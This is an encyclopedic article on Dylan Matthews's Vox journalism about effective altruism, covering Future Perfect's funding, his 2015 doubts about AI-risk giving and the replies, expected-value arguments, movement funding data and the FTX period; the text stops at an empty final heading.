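# Dylan Matthews's Vox writing on effective altruism, longtermism and AI risk

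## Matthews, Vox and the effective altruism movement

Dylan Matthews is an American journalist who worked at the news site Vox from February 2014 to late 2025. Much of his writing there was about effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In 2018 he helped found Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by the movement that covers important and neglected problems. He was himself an effective altruist, and he both criticised the movement and explained it to readers who had never heard of it. In August 2015 he doubted its growing concern with artificial intelligence, but he wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong.

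### The movement and its vocabulary

Effective altruists ask which charities do the most good per dollar, and the differences can be very large. Matthews used an example from a finance worker he interviewed for The Washington Post in May 2013. Training and providing a guide dog for one blind American costs about $40,000, which could instead cure between 400 and 2,000 people of blindness in developing countries.

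The philosopher Peter Singer published the moral argument behind such comparisons in 1972, before the movement began. He argued that a man does something terrible if he lets a toddler drown in a shallow pond because a rescue would ruin his suit and make him late. Singer saw no morally important difference between that man and a well-off person who could save a child abroad at modest cost but doesn't.

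Few people acted on this for decades. Then, Matthews wrote in 2013, some who took it seriously founded organisations. In the United States, two former hedge fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, created GiveWell, which uses randomised trials and similar evidence to judge how much good a donation does. Its top-rated charity at the time was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets and estimated that $2,500 could save a life. At Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income, usually a tenth, to effective charities. His colleague William MacAskill and a former student, Benjamin Todd, started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with the 80,000 or so hours of a working life.

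Earning to give, which came out of that career advice, means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. MacAskill named the practice in the February 2013 essay *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*.

Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A program with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it beats one that saves 50 for certain. The method gets more contentious when the stakes grow. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of 8,000 lives, counting only the eight billion or so people now alive. Longtermism is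 the view that protecting and improving the far future should be a main moral priority, because most people who will ever live may be born later. Longtermists would therefore put the total much higher than 8,000. The reasoning that favours bed nets over guide dogs can then favour work on preventing extinction over bed nets, if one trusts the probabilities and gives future people full weight.

Matthews came to the movement through the bed nets.

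### From the Washington Post to Vox

His 2013 article, *Join Wall Street. Save the world.*, opens with Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer science graduate of MIT who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm so that he could give the money away. An analyst at such a firm could earn well over $100,000. Half of that, at $2,500 a life, comes to at least twenty lives a year. Matthews then scaled the argument up. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $5 billion in 2010, and if he had lived on $30,000 and donated the rest he could have saved 3,000 times as many lives in one year as Ord could in eighty. (That holds only if the price of saving a life stays the same while billions pour in.)

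In a reported feature, Matthews wrote that neither MacAskill nor Ord thought earning to give was the best choice for most people, and that they also recommended policy work, advocacy and research. But he added his own opinion that none of those careers had outcomes "as immediate, obvious and large" as earning to give.

In response to the piece, one critic worried that Trigg was turning himself into a means rather than an end. 80,000 Hours replied that the people who would die of malaria if Trigg stopped donating were also ends in themselves. GiveWell's *Our take on "earning to give"* was less enthusiastic, arguing that general advice is much harder to give on careers than on donations because people's talents differ while their dollars are the same.

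GiveWell had already sought Matthews's advice on policy advocacy that April, some seven weeks before the article ran. It asked him which political issues mattered most from a humanitarian perspective and where more philanthropic money might have an effect. Open Philanthropy's *Dylan Matthews, Staff Reporter, Wonkblog at the Washington Post* (2013) records the conversation.

In February 2014 Matthews became one of Vox's first three employees, according to his author page, Vox's *Dylan Matthews*. The site's founders thought that daily news stories assumed background knowledge many readers lacked, and they set out to supply it. This approach suited Matthews, who was interested in philanthropy and liked technical papers. In April 2015 his article *You have $8 billion* profiled Open Philanthropy, a funder built around the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.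 Its staff were trying to rank causes by their importance and by how much funding could help. The article covered criminal justice reform, the prevention of recessions, and global catastrophic risks, including pandemics and AI. Matthews therefore already knew of the concern about AI when he attended EA Global, the movement's main conference series, that summer and wrote a report questioning the turn to AI risk.

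### Future Perfect

The idea for the section came from a running argument between Matthews and Ezra Klein, who later co-founded Vox. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, told an EA Global audience about it in October 2019. When the two men were covering Senate procedure at the Washington Post, Matthews would ask whether any of it was really important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was, "we'd never write about anything but malaria." They eventually asked themselves what they would cover if their only instruction was to write about the most important things in the world, especially those that few others were covering. Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025) repeats that question.

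Future Perfect launched on 15 October 2018 with a newsletter, a podcast and three writers: Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins. Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) reported that the Rockefeller Foundation was funding the section with $380,000 over 14 months. The foundation was not part of the effective altruism movement. Its spokesman said that ending poverty would take big bets by new people with wealth, and that examining what such bets achieve was in the public interest.

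The grant changed what the staff could write. In the 2019 talk, Piper of *Future Perfect* explained that it paid for the new hires and moved Matthews off the politics beat. It also freed the section from depending on page views, for which other Vox departments had targets. That mattered because readership varied widely by topic. Piper's article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people in a few days, while pieces on global health tended to reach only about 10,000 loyal readers. Piper thought that without grants the team would have shifted toward AI and meat substitutes.

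Piper's only hard number on whether the coverage had done any good came from GiveWell, which lets donors say what prompted them to give. Donors who cited Vox gave about $250,000 in 2018. That probably understates Vox's influence, since many donors don't answer the question or give directly to the charities. It is also a poor measure of Future Perfect, which existed for only the last eleven weeks of that year, although most people donate in that season. Piper acknowledged both problems and was even less sure about the benefits of publicity. An article on AI might persuade millions of readers that careless tech companies need regulating, when the harder message is that even careful developers face unsolved technical problems.

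Matthews was mostly proud in his own review of the year. He singled out stories with no news hook, including a colleague's on the closing of the charity No Lean Season and his own on preventing pesticide suicides. He doubted that Vox would otherwise have run many of them. He regretted writing too little about animal welfare, where the killing continues but nothing new happens from week to week. He also thought he knew too little about politics in China and India.

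Rockefeller did not renew its funding. Piper said then that Future Perfect would probably refuse money from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, because readers, and possibly the writers, might stop feeling that the staff could say what they thought. Her statement may have sounded broader, but it covered only those two organizations. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Future Perfect* lists Animal Charity Evaluators, which does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for global health, among the later donors. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and institutions, lists a foundation of the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried among Vox's donors.

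### Explainer or advocate

Matthews wrote in comments on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that he identifies as an effective altruist, donates to GiveWell and has signed the Giving What We Can pledge. He gave these as reasons not to write a book about the movement, since readers outside it might not find him credible. In another comment he said he cares a lot about persuading people of core EA ideas: impartial and effective giving, and the importance of global poverty, animals and future people.

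He had described journalism in similar terms before Future Perfect existed. In 80,000 Hours' *What do journalists say about journalism as a high-impact career?* (2015), he told MacAskill that the profession looked most promising for people drawn to opinion or advocacy journalism ("stories meant to sway opinions among elites") and for those who wrote on neglected subjects, where opinions are easier to shift. In Clearer Thinking's *Journalism in the age of AI* (2023), he said that telling readers what they already believe has basically no impact.

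Vox's rules do not fit this situation well. In its guidelines, Vox (2018) tells staff not to donate to causes that could compromise their coverage, and Vox (2026) keeps the rule. Future Perfect's ethics statement, on Matthews's author page, allows writers to cover organisations to which they have given money, with disclosure where relevant. The two policies are compatible only if donating to GiveWell, for example, does not compromise a writer's coverage of it. The guidelines' examples of conflicts of interest include family ties, investments and political activity, but not sincere membership of a philanthropic movement, which may shape coverage more than a donation would.

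Piper defended the section by saying that it covered the world through an "EA lens" but was not an EA project. She said it would send readers to GiveWell as long as GiveWell deserved it, and would report in detail if GiveWell turned out to be buying yachts with the donations.

Some of the sharpest complaints about Matthews came from people inside the movement who thought he served its ideas badly. In January 2019 a Forum user, kbog, posted *Vox's "Future Perfect" column frequently has flawed journalism*, which praised Piper's articles but criticized several by Matthews and a colleague, German Lopez. Some of the criticisms are stronger than others. Matthews had written that nuclear war could make "much or all of humankind" vanish. kbog called near-extinction a false alarm and estimated that even an unlimited exchange would cool the planet by only 2–3°C. A commenter named Denkenberger, who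 had modelled the same question, got a similar median estimate but also found about a 20 percent chance that agriculture would collapse. Matthews's phrase was loose, but that risk is too high to dismiss as a false alarm.

kbog also accused Matthews of misunderstanding expected value in an essay on whether it would be right to kill the infant Hitler. On this reading, Matthews treated the bare possibility of a worse outcome as a reason to give up on judging at all. Aidan O'Gara answered that Matthews had argued nearly the reverse: if foiling a nuclear terrorist plot saves millions of people now, that is a good reason to foil it, whatever the unknown long-run effects. kbog replied that the complaint was about weighing very uncertain possibilities against each other, which is a smaller complaint. The essay also turned out to date from 2015, and kbog softened "poor" to "flawed".

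The complaint about subject matter is more convincing. Future Perfect was devoted to the best ways of doing good, yet it ran pieces on Kamala Harris's record as a prosecutor and on how far Cory Booker's savings plan for children would narrow the American racial wealth gap. One commenter, casebash, said that failing to take an EA view is not the same as bad journalism. Another pointed out that the United States will always spend far more on its own poor than on foreign aid, so improving that spending is worth some attention. Both points are fair, but neither quite explains why Future Perfect chose these subjects. Matthews's Forum comments do. He said that Vox's internal evidence showed a left-leaning readership, and that when he wanted to persuade, he used arguments that would make sense to that audience. Aaron Gertler agreed that some of Vox's work was biased, but thought Future Perfect had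 produced more good journalism on EA causes in a few months than the whole press had before it.

None of this suggests that the movement is pleased with Matthews's coverage. The Forum's page about him, *Dylan Matthews*, by Pablo and Leo, lists six posts, four of which are rebuttals or criticisms.

Matthews is probably best described as an advocate for the movement's basic ideas who also criticised its priorities and institutions. In August 2022 he admitted to Vox's readers, in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, that he found it "somewhat hard to write dispassionately about this movement". At an EA conference the following year, he still referred to effective altruists as "we" while complaining that Anthropic, an AI company, had chosen only effective altruists as the first trustees of a body meant to oversee it. Because he sympathised with the movement, a reader can reasonably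 discount his praise of it a little and give his criticism extra weight.

### The move to Coefficient Giving

On 28 October 2025, Roush reported in *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* that Matthews was leaving for Open Philanthropy, which he had profiled ten years earlier. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November, and he started there in December as an associate program officer, according to his staff page, *Dylan Matthews*. He works on the $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, which aims to speed up technological progress and economic growth and lower the cost of living through grants in areas such as housing, energy and clinical trials. The Coefficient Giving team describes his part of the fund as including state capacity, meaning governments' ability to carry out their decisions, as well as interdisciplinary and new areas. Bryan Walsh, a senior Future Perfect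 editor, also left Vox for Coefficient Giving in August 2026, Roush reported in *Walsh departs Vox for Coefficient Giving*.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a 2026 essay on his own newsletter, Matthews gives one reason for leaving journalism, calling himself "a deeply conflict-averse person". He also identifies his current employer as Open Philanthropy, the effective altruism movement's largest funder, and he still writes about the movement and AI risk. He was a member of the movement when he covered it at Vox, but a news company paid his salary then.

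## The 2015 article doubting the turn to AI risk

The 2015 EA Global conference took place at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. Matthews's report for Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), came out that August under a headline that continued "I came away … worried." He began by praising effective altruism for saving lives, pushing philanthropy toward evidence through GiveWell, and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he wrote that the movement, which had started out mostly fighting global poverty, was increasingly about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

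Matthews had several worries, which can be judged separately. He thought effective altruism was drifting from poverty to AI because of the kind of people who belonged to it. He suspected that AI safety research might bring the danger closer. He also thought the case for that research was essentially to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of future people. By 2022 he had moved away from much of this, but the replies he got in 2015 are still the clearest test of his arguments.

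### The computer science majors

Matthews called the movement "very white, very male" and full of tech workers, and he thought this gave it blind spots. He wrote that people with computer science degrees had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research, which was also what they were good at.

Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, replied that December in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (Wiblin, 2015). He recalled that the first people to worry about AI risk were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, while he had been studying genetics and economics. Computer scientists had been rather resistant and were persuaded later. By his account, the belief also didn't flatter those who held it. Most of them saw no clear solution and thought they were unqualified to look for one, so they became anxious and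 despondent. Almost all had previously expected to do a lot of good in another cause, such as poverty or factory farming.

This is an insider's recollection, and Wiblin offered no survey to back it up. It still damages the story about self-interest. One commenter added that a computer scientist looking for money and glory would have done better to believe in earning to give, because the high pay was at tech companies and not in safety research. The complaint about homogeneity comes off better. Another commenter suggested that Matthews should have written "math and philosophy" instead of "CS", and a movement full of mathematicians and philosophers could have blind spots too. (A third told him to read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that set out the case for AI risk. He had read it, and had interviewed Bostrom about it for Vox a year before the conference.)

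Wiblin also thought the argument could not work even if its facts were right. If chefs and musicians were worried about AI and computer scientists were not, he argued, nobody would find the worry more convincing. A critic who dismisses the experts as self-interested and everyone else as uninformed cannot be persuaded by anyone. Ryan Carey, an effective altruist who had published one of the earliest rebuttals, made the same complaint. They were right that bias is no reason to ignore the experts, but it can be a reason to give them less weight and to look hard for people who know the field and have nothing to gain from its growth.

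### Safety research that might backfire

Matthews struggled to think of any way to tackle AI risk other than more AI research, which might itself make the catastrophe more likely. This is a case of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action makes things better or worse.

Carey replied that much of the work consisted of rallying researchers, reporting to politicians, forecasting the technology and thinking about strategy, rather than AI research. He said the technical work was meant to make safety advance faster than raw intelligence. He pointed to a recent talk in which Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor, recommended more research on having machines infer people's goals from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey thought it would be odd if all of these approaches increased the danger.

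It would be odd for all of them to backfire, but Matthews only needed enough of the ones that attracted money and talent to do so. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an opinion piece by Jacob Davis, made a similar complaint. Davis argued that interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers) and the reasoning that models write out before answering had all considerably improved performance, but that none had achieved alignment.

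Davis's examples don't settle whether the research did harm on balance, because he is a hostile critic and a technique that makes models more capable may also make them safer. But they show that Matthews had found a real problem. Carey's answer is more convincing for political and strategic work than for technical research that AI companies can sell.

### Working through Bostrom's numbers

When Matthews raised doubts about AI risk at the conference, people often answered that the probabilities hardly mattered, because so many people might live in the future that even a very small chance of reducing the risk would outweigh global poverty. He traced this reasoning to Bostrom, who had popularised the concept of existential risk. Scott Alexander quoted the central passage at length in his reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on Slate Star Codex.

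Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each, if humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains on computers. Even if this estimate had only a 1 percent chance of being correct, he wrote, cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be "worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

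A billionth is 10⁻⁹ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction in risk is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is the number of possible lives, multiplied by the credence in that number, multiplied by the reduction:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

This does not match the quotation. A hundred billion times a billion is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too small. To get 10²⁰ from the same credence and reduction in risk, Bostrom would have had to start from 10⁴² lives. Matthews then shrank the figure further by telling readers that the reduction would save "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people. Taken literally, that is about 101 billion lives, whereas Bostrom had written that it would save a hundred billion *times* as many as preventing the genocide.

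Neither slip helps the case against Bostrom, since the correct product is even larger than the one he gave. But it is strange that an error of ten billion makes no difference to his conclusion, and it is easy to understand why Matthews distrusts the argument.

Matthews's stated objection was that nobody understood the risks well enough to say how much a donation would reduce them. Giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity working on AI risk, might cut the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, leaving out the 1 percent discount. Or it might cut the chance by only 10⁻⁶⁶ (Alexander counted the zeroes), which would save a tiny fraction of one life.

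He needed a number that small because the break-even point is so low. At the 2013 estimate of $2,500 per life, $1,000 spent on bed nets saves 0.4 lives. After the discount, Bostrom's future contains 10⁵⁰ expected lives. The donation to MIRI saves more expected lives than the bed nets if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4 ÷ 10⁵⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁵¹.

Alexander replied that "nothing is ever 10^-66" and gave an example. A man is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when, in the same second, a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper then falls on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the man has won the lottery for the second week running. Multiplying rough odds for each event gives about 10⁻⁶⁵. So anyone who puts the chance that a donation helps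 at 10⁻⁶⁶ is claiming that this whole series of events is ten times more likely. Matthews meant the number to express doubt, but a probability that low amounts to near-certainty that the donation won't work.

Alexander also mentioned asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well, and it is far above 10⁻⁶⁶. The same multiplication then applies without any guess about AI. If Matthews rejected the conclusion there too, his reason could not be that the probability is imprecise.

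Matthews's objection is stronger when combined with his worry about backfiring. The expected value of a donation depends on the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. That difference can be close to zero, or negative, even if neither chance is absurdly small. Alexander's accidents show that one shouldn't assign a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶ to a single event, but not that the difference is positive. With 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, the case for donating depends on its being positive.

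### The wizard and Pascal's mugging

Matthews's more famous objection was that this reasoning would justify almost anything. In his example, a wizard says that humanity is about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at about 10⁻¹⁹. But if 10⁵² future lives depend on it, paying him saves around 10³³ lives in expectation (Matthews wrote 10³², but the difference doesn't affect the argument), so by this reasoning you should pay.

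This is Pascal's mugging, the problem that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can dominate an expected-value calculation. Matthews attributed it to Bostrom, but Carey pointed out that it began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who presented it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. Doubting the wizard more strongly helps surprisingly little. Ten dollars spent on bed nets saves 0.004 lives, so the nets are the better use of the money only if you put the chance that the wizard delivers below about 1 in 10⁵⁴.

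Alexander's rule against assigning absurdly small probabilities makes this worse, because anyone who follows it, accepts the figure of 10⁵² lives and always maximises expected value has to pay the wizard. Alexander did not hold all three views. He agreed that the argument was on "very shaky philosophical ground", and said the AI risk movement did not depend on it and seldom used it. His reply defeats Matthews's point about zeroes but does not resolve the problem of the wizard.

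Carey instead argued that AI risk was nothing like Pascal's mugging. MIRI had disowned that argument years earlier because it believed that the chance of doing useful work was substantial. For the comparison to hold, Matthews needed to show that this chance was tiny, and he spent about a paragraph on it. He doubted that human-level AI was possible, that intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people, that AI systems would be agents with goals instead of tools, and that anyone could define a "friendly" machine. Carey answered that AI researchers, at the median, gave even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. He added that intelligence had given humans dominion over animals, and that a sufficiently powerful tool would let one person rule everyone else.

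More importantly, Carey said, being unsure whether these things are true is a reason to give them a probability nearer to 50 percent than to 10⁻⁵⁰. Carey thought Matthews had mistaken deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. Carey also borrowed Wiblin's comparison with a volunteer on an American presidential campaign, who has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, yet nobody calls volunteering a Pascal's mugging.

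This is the best of the replies, but it skips a step. A 50% chance that advanced AI is dangerous does not give a donation anything like a 50% chance of helping. The donation's chance depends on how much the whole field of research could reduce the danger and how much one more donor adds to that field, so for $1,000 it may well be one in many millions. That is small in the way a campaign volunteer's chance of changing an election is small, and the case for donating does not have to rely on 10⁵² future people. Spending $1 billion on bed nets would save 400,000 lives if the price stayed at $2,500 per life. Spending it on AI safety would do as well, counting only the eight billion people now alive, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 20,000. One may doubt that it would, but that is a doubt about AI and research, which evidence can help settle.

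Matthews was right about the argument he heard at the conference, but wrong to treat it as the whole case. Bostrom had published that argument, and attendees repeated it to Matthews as a reason not to care about the probabilities, although a much stronger one was available.

### Poverty as a rounding error

Some of the article's criticisms, such as the one involving the remark about poverty, don't depend on any view about AI. If 10⁵⁰ expected lives are at stake, all the lives that bed nets will ever save are negligible by comparison, whether the threat is AI, an asteroid or a pandemic. The remark follows from counting all possible future people at full value, and someone who finds it repugnant is objecting to that premise or to maximising expected value.

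Sebastian Farquhar and Michelle Hutchinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism rejected it outright. In *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015), they wrote that dismissing the suffering of poor people "is not defensible". They added, following GiveWell, that reducing poverty also benefits the long term, because healthier and better-educated people build stronger economies and have fewer conflicts. Their moral statement is clear, but their argument about the long term is weaker. A longtermist will ask how much reducing poverty lowers the risk of extinction compared with working on that risk directly, and Farquhar and Hutchinson gave no answer.

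They conceded more on other points, finding "some truth" in Matthews's charge that the movement congratulated itself too much. Their organisation employed someone full-time to make the movement more inclusive. Matthews had also warned that a movement which took meta-charity (raising money and recruits for other charities) too far would become very good at expanding itself but not necessarily at helping anyone.

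In response to Matthews's claim that the movement was drifting toward AI, Farquhar and Hutchinson said that people focused on AI were a minority. GiveWell, Giving What We Can and other leading groups still worked mainly on poverty. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy, spoke at the conference just before the panel Matthews focused on. All of this is compatible with his article, because he had described a trend and the minority focused on AI could still have been growing.

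Other effective altruists thought Matthews had noticed something real. One who favoured poverty charities wrote in the discussion of Carey's reply that people increasingly dismissed poverty as a cause, and that some organisations emphasised it in their publicity to recruit members they could later steer toward existential risk. He had not been at the conference and declined to name the organisations, so the charge is hard to check.

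### Where the money goes now

In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Lucas Moore (2026) of Giving What We Can estimates that charities recommended or funded by the movement's evaluators and grantmakers received about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly half went to global health. About 30 percent went to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, up from 20 percent in 2024.

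| Share of money in 2025 | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Climate change | 5% | – | 10% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 5% |

These figures are rough, and Moore sorted them with the help of an AI model. They are also a limited guide to what effective altruists believe, because Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together account for about 80 percent of the money. Excluding Coefficient Giving's money, about a tenth went to catastrophic risks, a smaller share than in 2024.

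Davis, writing in Jacobin, looked only at Coefficient Giving and found a stronger tilt toward long-term risks. He counted nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as going to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. He used a public database of grants, and such databases can be badly incomplete. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) noted that Coefficient Giving's own database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

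By both counts, the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, now spends more on catastrophic risks than on global health. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and more than $1 billion is expected for 2026. As recently as March, its chief executive warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

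Matthews was therefore right about the direction, but the money for AI has not come out of the money for poverty. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and it has since raised that to $1 billion, calling the increase a "one-off surge". GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organization made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Grant totals don't show whether people in the movement still care as much about poverty.

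The division may soon change again. Anthropic went public in November 2026. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story on KQED. Moore cautions that nobody knows when the expected new money will arrive, or whether the donors will spend it according to effective altruist principles. If they do, much of the movement's budget will come from people who got rich building AI, and Matthews's 2015 question about whose interests shape the movement's choice of causes will be harder to dismiss than it was when Wiblin answered it.

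## Longtermism, money and FTX: two articles of 2022

Four years after the Google conference, Matthews returned to the argument about future people and found it harder to dismiss. His newsletter essay *The case for caring about the year 3000* (2019) explained "strong longtermism", which the Oxford philosophers MacAskill and Hilary Greaves defend. They hold that someone judging an action can often ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties. The argument depends on the premises that even a 1 percent chance of humanity lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable implies an expected total of at least a quadrillion future people, and that everyone counts equally, whenever they live.

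Matthews thought the obvious objection was that nobody knows how to influence the far future reliably. He took an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which a fifth-century German bandit spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Hitler. Greaves and MacAskill answered by listing things they thought would help, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war or pandemics. Matthews still called himself mostly "short-termist". He gave to poverty charities because he was much more confident that people knew how to prevent malaria deaths than how to keep humanity going for another thousand years. But he conceded that the longer-term problem might deserve more of his time and money.

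### The August article and the billions

By August 2022, when Matthews published *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*, the movement had a great deal of money to spend on that problem. He opened with his first EA Global, in 2015. He had asked the organisers to pay for his flight and hotel, and when they replied that they were short of cash, he felt ashamed of having asked for money that could have bought bed nets. In 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation offered 10 to 25 effective altruists a trip to the Bahamas, with up to six months' housing and $10,000 each.

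Bankman-Fried had discovered effective altruism as a student at MIT and decided to earn to give. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Matthews put the movement's resources at about $26.6 billion, the sum of Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth ($12.8 billion) and that of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna ($13.8 billion). Both fortunes had roughly halved since their peaks, but together they still exceeded the Ford Foundation's $17.4 billion.

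Bankman-Fried and three colleagues set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It gave away $132 million in a little over four months. Open Philanthropy had given about $480 million to longtermist causes in seven years. To spend so quickly, the Future Fund gave more than a hundred people budgets of up to millions of dollars to grant as they liked.

Ordinary donors mattered less as a result. Jeff Kaufman, whom Matthews had profiled in 2013, and his wife Julia Wise gave away $400,000 in 2021, about half their income. Open Philanthropy gave more than a thousand times as much that year. Kaufman left Google to work on detecting pandemics, partly because the movement no longer needed his donations as much.

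The article's case for longtermism rested on a far smaller number than Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. It used an estimate by the economist Max Roser, who assumed that the population settles at 11 billion, that people live to 88 on average, and that humanity lasts another 800,000 years, which would give it the lifespan of a typical mammal species. That means about 125 million births a year (11 billion ÷ 88), or 100 trillion future people. Since about 117 billion people have lived so far, about 99.9 percent of all humans would be still to come.

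Matthews combined this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit argued that the difference between the two wars is much larger than that between peace and the first war. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But if the survivors of the first war would have rebuilt, the second also prevents 100 trillion future lives.

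Matthews did not return to the wizard example he had used in 2015 to show where such arithmetic leads, but Roser's figure changes its result. A 10⁻¹⁹ chance of saving 10¹⁴ people is worth 0.00001 lives, while $10 spent on bed nets saves 0.004 at the 2013 price, so the nets are the better choice. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is still worth 100 million lives. A longtermist can therefore make a strong case without figures that would also justify paying the wizard.

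### His change of mind about AI

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill reduces longtermism to three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives go better. By August 2022, Matthews mostly accepted the first two but doubted the third, especially for AI.

He no longer doubted the danger itself. He wrote that he had been "wrong for a silly reason" in 2015, when he thought the idea of superintelligent AI was ridiculous. He now thought AI had improved too fast to ignore, and he cited a poll in which leading researchers gave roughly even odds of AI surpassing humans at all tasks by 2059, within his expected lifetime. His retraction did not extend to his 2015 worry that safety work might backfire.

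His example was Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which was meant to help create a setting for technical research on AI safety. OpenAI went on to build the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. Matthews thought the grant might have made AI safer or might have sped up the arrival of dangerous systems, and that nobody knew which. Funders who don't know what works can often try many projects and hope that one succeeds, but that is a good strategy only if the failures merely waste money, and under sign uncertainty some of them do damage. So he had not started giving to AI or other longtermist causes. With bed nets, he wrote, "I know for sure that I'm actually helping, not hurting."

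But a grant to a company that builds advanced AI is close to the worst case, so it does not explain why Matthews also held back from causes such as pandemic preparedness, where a donor can find projects with much less potential to backfire. His certainty about bed nets is also hard to reconcile with Lenman's bandit, because a child saved from malaria may have terrible descendants too. One can answer that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out, whereas the OpenAI grant could do harm in a specific and foreseeable way. That answer supports the distinction, but it justifies Matthews only in expecting bed nets to help, rather than in claiming to know that they do.

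### What he warned of and what he missed

Matthews worried that the movement depended on a few very rich people, so that a fall in cryptocurrency or Facebook shares could wipe out much of its budget. He also worried about their involvement in politics. Bankman-Fried had spent $10 million on the campaign of Carrick Flynn, a longtime effective altruist who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in Oregon. The spending made sense to people in the movement because Congress had no dedicated champion of AI safety or pandemic prevention. Oregon's *Willamette Week* presented it as a crypto baron's attempt to buy a seat, and Bankman-Fried was lobbying Congress on crypto regulation at the time.

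Matthews called the campaign a "big optical blunder" and expected the problem to grow. A charity can hand out bed nets without changing any laws, but preventing pandemics or an AI catastrophe takes government action, and American voters are not used to politicians who represent people who will be born in a million years.

Matthews considered that Bankman-Fried's wealth might shrink or embarrass the movement, but not that some of it might belong to FTX's customers. He came closest to raising that possibility near the end of the article, where he feared everything could "come crashing down" and mentioned the donors' actions as well as their fortunes.

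It is hard to blame Matthews for missing the fraud. The lawyer Ridge Barker pointed out in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* that Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had backed FTX, and that investors with huge resources had examined it without finding the problem.

### The December article

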